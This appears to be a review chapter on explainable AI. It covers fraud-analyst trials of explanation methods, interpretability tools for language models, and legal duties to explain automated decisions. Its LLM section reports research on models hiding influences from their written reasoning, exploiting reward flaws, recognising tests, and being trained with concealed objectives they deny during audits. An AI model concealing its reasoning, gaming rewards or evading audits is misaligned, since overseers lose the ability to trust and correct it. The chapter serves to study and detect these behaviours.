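Most of these experiments used volunteers or artificial tasks. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) instead worked with three professional fraud analysts and the model that an online shop used. The model approves or rejects most purchases automatically and sends uncertain cases to analysts.

The analysts first judged 200 purchases from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. They then judged 300 with each of three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which computes feature attributions for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

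Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with the same analysts and shop, using 500 purchases in each condition. They added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed useless features, such as the seconds in the transaction's time stamp.

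| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first trial | Time per case, first trial | Accuracy, second trial | Time per case, second trial | Revenue lost, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 66 s | 10.0% |
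| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With useless features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62 s | 9.7% |

In the first trial, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to little better than a coin toss. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. In the second trial, the score improved accuracy, and adding explanations had no measurable effect except to slow the analysts down. They took about 16 seconds longer per case with SHAP than with the score alone.

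Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes to match the analysts' real work. The first trial had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, but only 15% of the purchases that analysts review are fraudulent, so the second trial used that rate. It also let analysts pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. The researchers counted each such case as correct but added ten minutes to its time. With the score, analysts passed on 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved per case.

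The second trial also measured money. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but approving a fraudulent purchase costs the shop much more than blocking a legitimate one. For a $100 purchase, Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of a missed fraud at $300, which covers the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. They put the cost of wrongly blocking a customer at $80, because the shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. The share of revenue lost is then

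$$\frac{0.8\,B + 3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where $B$ is the value of the legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, $F$ is the value of the fraudulent ones they approved, and $L$ is the value of all legitimate purchases. The 4 stands for each purchase plus the future business it brings.

When fraud is rare, a trial that measures only accuracy could favour the wrong tool. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time and, if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, would lose 13% of revenue. Both the accuracy and the loss would be higher than any in the table. In the second trial, LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, because analysts who used it caught 39% of frauds, compared with 49% for those who saw only the score. These differences between LIME and the score alone were not statistically significant.

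The analysts must have used the score differently in the second trial, because the fraud rate and the new measure don't fully explain why the two trials disagree. With the score alone, they caught 25% of frauds in the first trial and 49% in the second. If we apply the first trial's error rates to data with 15% fraud, accuracy is about 77% with data only, 72% with the score alone, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The score alone still comes last, and it also comes last on revenue if all purchases have the same value.

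Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistically high number of frauds in the first trial may have confused analysts who expected fewer. The analysts also had more practice by the second trial. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. But the apparent benefit of explanations in the first trial depended on an unusually poor result with the score alone, and that result came from only 200 purchases.

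The fake explanations are the most informative addition because, if real explanations had improved decisions, a trial without fake ones could not have shown whether the content helped or whether any list of features would have made analysts think harder. Real and fake explanations led to similar decisions.

The second trial has its own weaknesses. All three analysts saw the conditions in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. Among the explanations, SHAP came first and the fake ones came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. The analysts received no feedback on their decisions, although they do in their normal work. Three people are too few to show how other analysts would respond, though no others were available for this work.

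### Why more trust is not evidence of benefit

The analysts in the second trial felt that the explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME, which produced the most confidence, also produced the largest loss of revenue. The analysts could tell real explanations from fake ones, since their confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone when the features were random or useless, but their decisions were no worse with the fake explanations than with the real ones.

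Clinicians' trust or confidence also rose in 24 of the 33 assessments from imaging studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. But Buçinca and colleagues argue that explanations should produce the right amount of trust, because people who trust the AI too much overlook its errors and those who trust it too little ignore its good advice.

Lower trust is sometimes the better result. The review of clinical studies found that explanations of incorrect advice could lower clinicians' trust in the AI, which may have made them less likely to follow the advice. Researchers who measured only how much people trust a system would count this as a failure. To find out whether trust is justified, they have to record separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, with and without the explanation.

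### When explanations helped

Explanations have helped most clearly when they gave people information they lacked. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier studies. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference. Most people can already tell, so highlighting a word like "terrible" adds little. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing.

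*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether explanations help people tell AI-written text from human writing. People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time. Five kinds of explanation raised this to between 51.2% and 55.2%. A language model trained to write explanations using data on people's decisions raised it to 63.8%. The text-only group saw no AI advice, so comparisons with that group don't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it pointed to. The comparison with the other five kinds does show that training on human decisions helped.

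The same experiment gives a reason not to replace human participants with simulated ones. A language model used in place of the participants was right 76.4% of the time with explanations that left people close to chance. Training on the language model's decisions instead of people's produced explanations that raised human accuracy to only 55.2%.

Explanations can also help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw its route marked on the maze. Checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. In hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Seeing the route made no clear difference in easy mazes, which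 people could solve themselves with little effort.

Davis and colleagues describe a similar success. People had to identify a tree's species from a picture of one leaf. With only the AI's prediction, they did about as well as the AI alone, probably because they mostly copied its answers. With explanations, which showed example leaves to compare with the picture, they did better than the AI.

A feature attribution rarely allows this kind of check. If an explanation lists the billing address as the main sign of fraud, an analyst knows where to look but not whether the purchase is fraudulent. After the second fraud trial, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data. One had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and another had checked every explanation, which took time.

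Giving people only part of the explanation may also help, by making them do some of the thinking themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared full, partial and no explanations in experiments with 474 people, who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. It concludes that partial explanations can be useful where accepting wrong advice would be dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

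People may also need feedback to learn when an AI's explanations indicate a mistake. An earlier analysis of 74 studies comparing people, AI and the two together found that, on average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed these studies, looking at whether participants learned the correct answer after each case.

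In studies that provided explanations but no feedback, people with AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Only ten of the 74 gave feedback in any condition. Most experiments therefore resemble a user's first hour with a tool, and may underestimate what an experienced user could learn from its explanations.

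When none of these conditions holds, an organisation may do better to combine people's judgments with the AI's in another way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, when they disagree, a second person decides. This method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone, but the method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. It did worse than advice with an explanation at spotting fake hotel reviews, which people without help judged correctly only 51.1% of the time.

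## Explaining large language models: comparisons with simpler tools, and audits

Most of the models in these trials returned a score or a label. A large language model returns text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a feature attribution that scored every prompt token for every answer token would contain 500,000 scores. Researchers therefore often study the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

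| Tool | What it returns | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a score for one property chosen in advance | Does the activity contain information about this property? |
| Sparse autoencoder | a few active features, which someone labels afterwards | Which recurring patterns are present here? |
| Activity-to-text tool | a description in ordinary language | What might be present that nobody thought to test for? |
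| Written reasoning | the text the model produces before its answer | Which steps did the model write down? |

### How each tool works

To build a linear probe, researchers collect texts with and without some property, such as a mention of Italy, and run the model on them. They record the activation $h$ for each text and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

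is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe also can't go beyond the question it was trained on. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that probes can address whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what the objective is.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

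$$z = g(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $g$ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$, where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries, so the network has to rebuild the activation from as few features as possible. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which about ten are active at a time.

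The features come without names, so another language model usually generates a label for each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. These labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that almost perfectly separated Italy from other countries. Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, was active for the English phrase but not for the French one.

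Activity-to-text tools skip the labelling step. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, a model had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without ever writing it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the goal. Such answers are hard to evaluate. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. People could then learn as much by reading the text themselves.

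*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Both first learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and training then rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. After training, the two copies together recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

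This training does not reward true statements. For a text about a dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and confirm them in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

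The fourth tool, written reasoning, needs no access to the model's activations. The reasoning can affect the answer, because each new token depends on the tokens already written. But the answer also depends on the prompt and on computations that never appear as words, so the reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

If a feature labelled "baseball" represents baseball in the model, it should be active in texts about baseball, and strengthening it, which researchers call steering, should make the model write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions for 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

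To test detection, a language model wrote passages that contained each concept, and a method's score was the probability that it rated a random passage with the concept above a random one without it. To test steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

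| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
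| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It beat the sparse autoencoder on both tests. Wu and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input to detection, where both did worse than chance.

Probes detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but were much worse at steering the model. Suppressor variables may be part of the reason. The difference in means leaves out directions that only cancel noise, because their average is the same whether or not the concept is present. A probe's weights can include these directions, as in Haufe and colleagues' two-feature example, and steering the model along them may not produce the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe's earlier work for the same reason when they take a feature's meaning from the decoder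 instead of the encoder.

Counting words without looking inside the model scored 0.914, so the detection test is weak evidence of whether a tool can find something that isn't obvious from the text. The test does show that labels were a large part of the autoencoders' problem, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

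Jørgensen and Hansen responded to this result by changing how features get their labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. With these features, steering scored close to LoRA fine-tuning on several forums, but below prompting.

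The reply shows that some features affect the output as their labels suggest. This may not hold for a typical feature, because the procedure kept only the best matches and discarded rare tags. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the concepts were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products, since they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model. They value it as a way to check whether a label is right.

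Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and trained probes on autoencoder features and on raw activations. They imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then tests it on new data. If autoencoders are useful, adding them to the candidates should improve the result on new data.

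With plenty of data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or the classes were very unequal. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, the living-room feature's detection score fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French.

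Weak comparisons can exaggerate the advantage of autoencoder probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let these probes use every token of a text but limited the other probes to the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of tasks. When the other probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Autoencoders helped the researchers notice problems in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the most predictive features was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, so a probe could separate the two groups without learning anything about their style. Another feature suggested that many sentences labelled as grammatical were not. But the researchers made the same discoveries with logistic regression by looking at the texts or tokens it scored highest. The autoencoders were mostly just more convenient, since their features already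 had labels and a probe built from them splits into several readable parts.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what swayed the answer

Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest way to investigate why it gave an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether this method is reliable. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

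Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The team also trained models on tasks where a planted flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A mention of the hint is therefore much more informative than its absence. Suppose a hint sways 40 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in only 10 of those 40. The hint still swayed 30 of the 90 answers that don't mention it, so a reader who sees no mention can lower the probability that the hint mattered only from 40% to 33%.

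Models could easily use these hints without writing out any steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to long calculations than to simple influences such as flattery or a suggested answer.

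That advantage shrinks as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text may recover some of what its written reasoning leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to look for signs that a model had recognized a test without writing so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the tool's descriptions suggested this in 26% of transcripts from a standard set of programming tasks, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against a known answer, but the signs became rarer when the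 researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, as we would expect if the tool detects test recognition.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

Debugging a language model is harder when training has taught it to hide the fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it, because the documents claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Further training made the model deny that it was trying to exploit these errors.

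Four teams who knew none of this then looked for anything concerning in the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. The successful teams could all search data that described the planted errors, so we can't tell from this exercise how much the autoencoders contributed. But the results do show that access is important, and outside auditors often lack it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that such auditors can generally only send inputs to an unreleased model and read its outputs.

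Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which could repeat the search with different tools. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model whatever other tools it had. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if one of them was right.

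The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied document openings, which the audited model then completed as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write such inputs itself, these methods added nothing, partly because it often didn't use them.

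Tools that read or change the model's activity helped only with some models. The table shows the average effect of five of these tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, compared with chat alone.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| documents describing it | examples of evasive answers | +6.7 points |
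| conversations showing it | examples of evasive answers | about +1 point |
| documents describing it | evasive answers, with confessions penalized | −3.5 points |
| conversations showing it | evasive answers, with confessions penalized | −3.8 points |

For the models in the last row, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor doesn't know in advance how a real fault arose, so a tool that works only on the first row's models could create false confidence.

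A tool can also return the right evidence without helping the investigator. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. Steering a model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported having faults they didn't have.

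The autoencoder clearly helped in another case, a model that criticized proposed AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that generate varied inputs.

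Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to use the same tools more effectively, so the ranking may change. The planted behaviours came from brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces in a model's activity than a fault that develops gradually. If so, the weak results for tools that read this activity are more worrying.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested natural language autoencoders on the model that Marks and colleagues built. They found that AI investigators with these tools discovered the cause of the model's behaviour more often than investigators with other tools, and could do so without the model's training data. Dubach puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, which is four to five times that of the alternatives but still means that most investigations failed.

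### Judging interpretability by its uses

Results like these have changed what the leading laboratories want from interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now chooses concrete problems and measures its progress on them. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explain why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

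Their main example of what went wrong is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured success by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The team learned much more by testing predictions. One was that probes built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

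Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a task whose result would change a researcher's mind about whether the work is succeeding. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's reasoning, and developing new methods only if those fail.

They illustrate the approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognizing when it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need a full account of the network to learn that the original result was misleading.

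Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides the decline in informative written reasoning, he points to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know which parts of the situation led the model to act as it did. The team also wants to use a model's internal activity to help monitor it.

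### The case for basic research

Nanda and colleagues don't think ambitious research should stop, and they accept that it might succeed with more time. Richard Ngo made a stronger case for it in a comment on their post, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that scientists can rarely predict their uses. He gave the example of Newton, who could not have planned his work around the later applications of mechanics, especially if he had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

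Practical tools depend on basic research for cases with known answers. This is a better argument for basic research than Ngo's examples, which are all successes, because most of the curious people who found nothing have been forgotten. For example, earlier work on how Claude Haiku 3.5 writes couplets found that it represents a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same couplet to check their text descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6, which also mentioned the rabbit. They changed the description to fit a mouse, turned it back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model, which worked about half the time. Without the earlier finding, they would have had less reason to believe that the description was more than a plausible guess.

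Tests of usefulness can also lead researchers to reject a method too early. After AxBench, a laboratory might reasonably have given up on steering with sparse autoencoders, but Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results by changing the labels and the choice of features. A poor score doesn't show whether the problem is the features, their labels or the way people use them, and finding out requires research into how models represent concepts.

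Anyone who claims that a tool helps auditors or developers still needs to compare it with simpler ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same distinction. They want explanation methods judged by what people can do with them, but they mainly criticize methods promoted as useful, not research that aims to understand deep learning. Such research still needs its own checks, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest studying small models trained on board games, where researchers know which features the model should represent and can check whether an autoencoder finds them.

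## Legal duties to explain, and what explanations contribute to them

People rejected by a model can rarely test an explanation of the decision, and they learn only what the law requires the company to disclose. Disclosure laws rarely mention explanation algorithms. They specify what the recipient must be able to understand or do, but not whether a list of SHAP values or a counterfactual explanation would be enough.

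### Access to the logic of a decision in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a computer to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person without human involvement only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can express their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

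Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes years of academic debate over whether the recital creates an enforceable right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union resolved much of this uncertainty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the rating. The company had already said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting"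 in her score, and it replied that trade secrecy protected it from saying more.

In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this inadequate. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

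The Court of Justice summarized its answer in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

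An acceptable explanation therefore lies between a vague remark about weighting and a bare formula. In the loan example, the bank could tell an applicant with savings but no steady job that it used only those two facts, that approval requires 40 points, and that a job would have raised the score from 20 to 50. This is a counterfactual explanation with some information about the data. SHAP values would fit the duty less well, because most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed could not describe what such scores mean. But the Court presented varying the data as one possible way to meet the duty, and did not say it would always be sufficient.

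If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

One company scored CK and another refused her, so each might have claimed that the other had the duty to explain. A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA closes this gap. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

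### The AI Act and American credit law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This protects those organisations more than the people being assessed. Bordt and colleagues analyzed an earlier draft with very similar wording and concluded that it probably did not require explanations in the sense computer scientists give the term. The draft did not specify what interpreting an output involves technically.

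Under Article 86, an organisation that bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system must, if the affected person asks, clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation.

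Under the Act as adopted, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, so the latest version of the Act may give different dates.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Because the duty is in the statute, regulators can change their guidance on how it applies to algorithms, but only Congress can abolish it.

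A list of reasons can leave out what a counterfactual explanation would include. For example, a lender can truthfully name "high debts" as a reason without saying how much lower the debts would have to be for approval. Feature attributions seem to suit the duty to give reasons, because they rank features, but the ranking depends on the method and the baseline.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls the models it relies on. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, which covered managing the risk that a faulty or misused model causes losses. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

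The guidance in SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that they assess a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Explanations play a small part in assessing the design, for which the guidance says that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

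The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, but it covers other AI models, such as a conventional neural network for credit scoring. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications therefore has to work out suitable controls from its general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

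The OCC also withdrew the model risk section of its handbook. For models whose design is hard to evaluate, that section had called for a judgment on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) had cited it as an example of how supervisors could set standards for explanations. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors around the world.

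Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that few national authorities have specific guidance on model risk, and that most of this guidance does not mention explainability. Under it, however, directors should understand models well enough to challenge them, and independent staff should check that the design makes sense. These expectations are hard to meet for a deep neural network. They are also stricter for riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating, so explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain. Models from outside suppliers make the expectations harder to meet, and authorities differ on how to treat them. American and Japanese guidance allowed banks to adapt their checks when a supplier withheld information, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

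According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations only partly meet supervisors' needs. The explanations may misrepresent how a model reached its output, change greatly after a small change in the data, or not apply to other customers. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still suggest that banks use several methods for complex models, since a single method may not be informative enough. This will help only if the supervisor specifies which question each method should be used to answer. Otherwise, a bank whose methods give different results can choose which to emphasize.

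They also propose allowing some models that fall slightly short of the standards for explanations if they clearly perform much better than simpler models. The bank would have to test their stability often, monitor their outputs, keep people involved and be ready to switch them off. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain risks or set a minimum for the result. These safeguards rely on direct evidence of how a model behaves, which a supervisor can obtain but an individual customer usually cannot.

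### When the provider chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the aims of these laws when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. In debugging or scientific research, everyone involved wants the explanation to reveal as much as possible. But a bank that expects a refused applicant to use the explanation against it has a reason to prefer one that leaves the applicant nothing to contest.

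This conflict would matter less if every decision had one correct explanation, because the law could then require the bank to give it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single internal reason for a decision. The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of algorithm, the algorithm's settings, the data it compares the applicant with, and the exact shape of the boundary between approval and refusal. When the researchers applied four algorithms to the same prediction about one person's income, SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave its highest rank to the ninth.

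In the loan model, changing the comparison alone changes the explanation. The table shows the SHAP values for the refused applicant with savings but no job.

| Bank compares the applicant with | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| someone who has neither (0 points) | 0 | +20 |
| one applicant of each kind (20 points on average) | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| someone who has both (50 points) | −30 | 0 |

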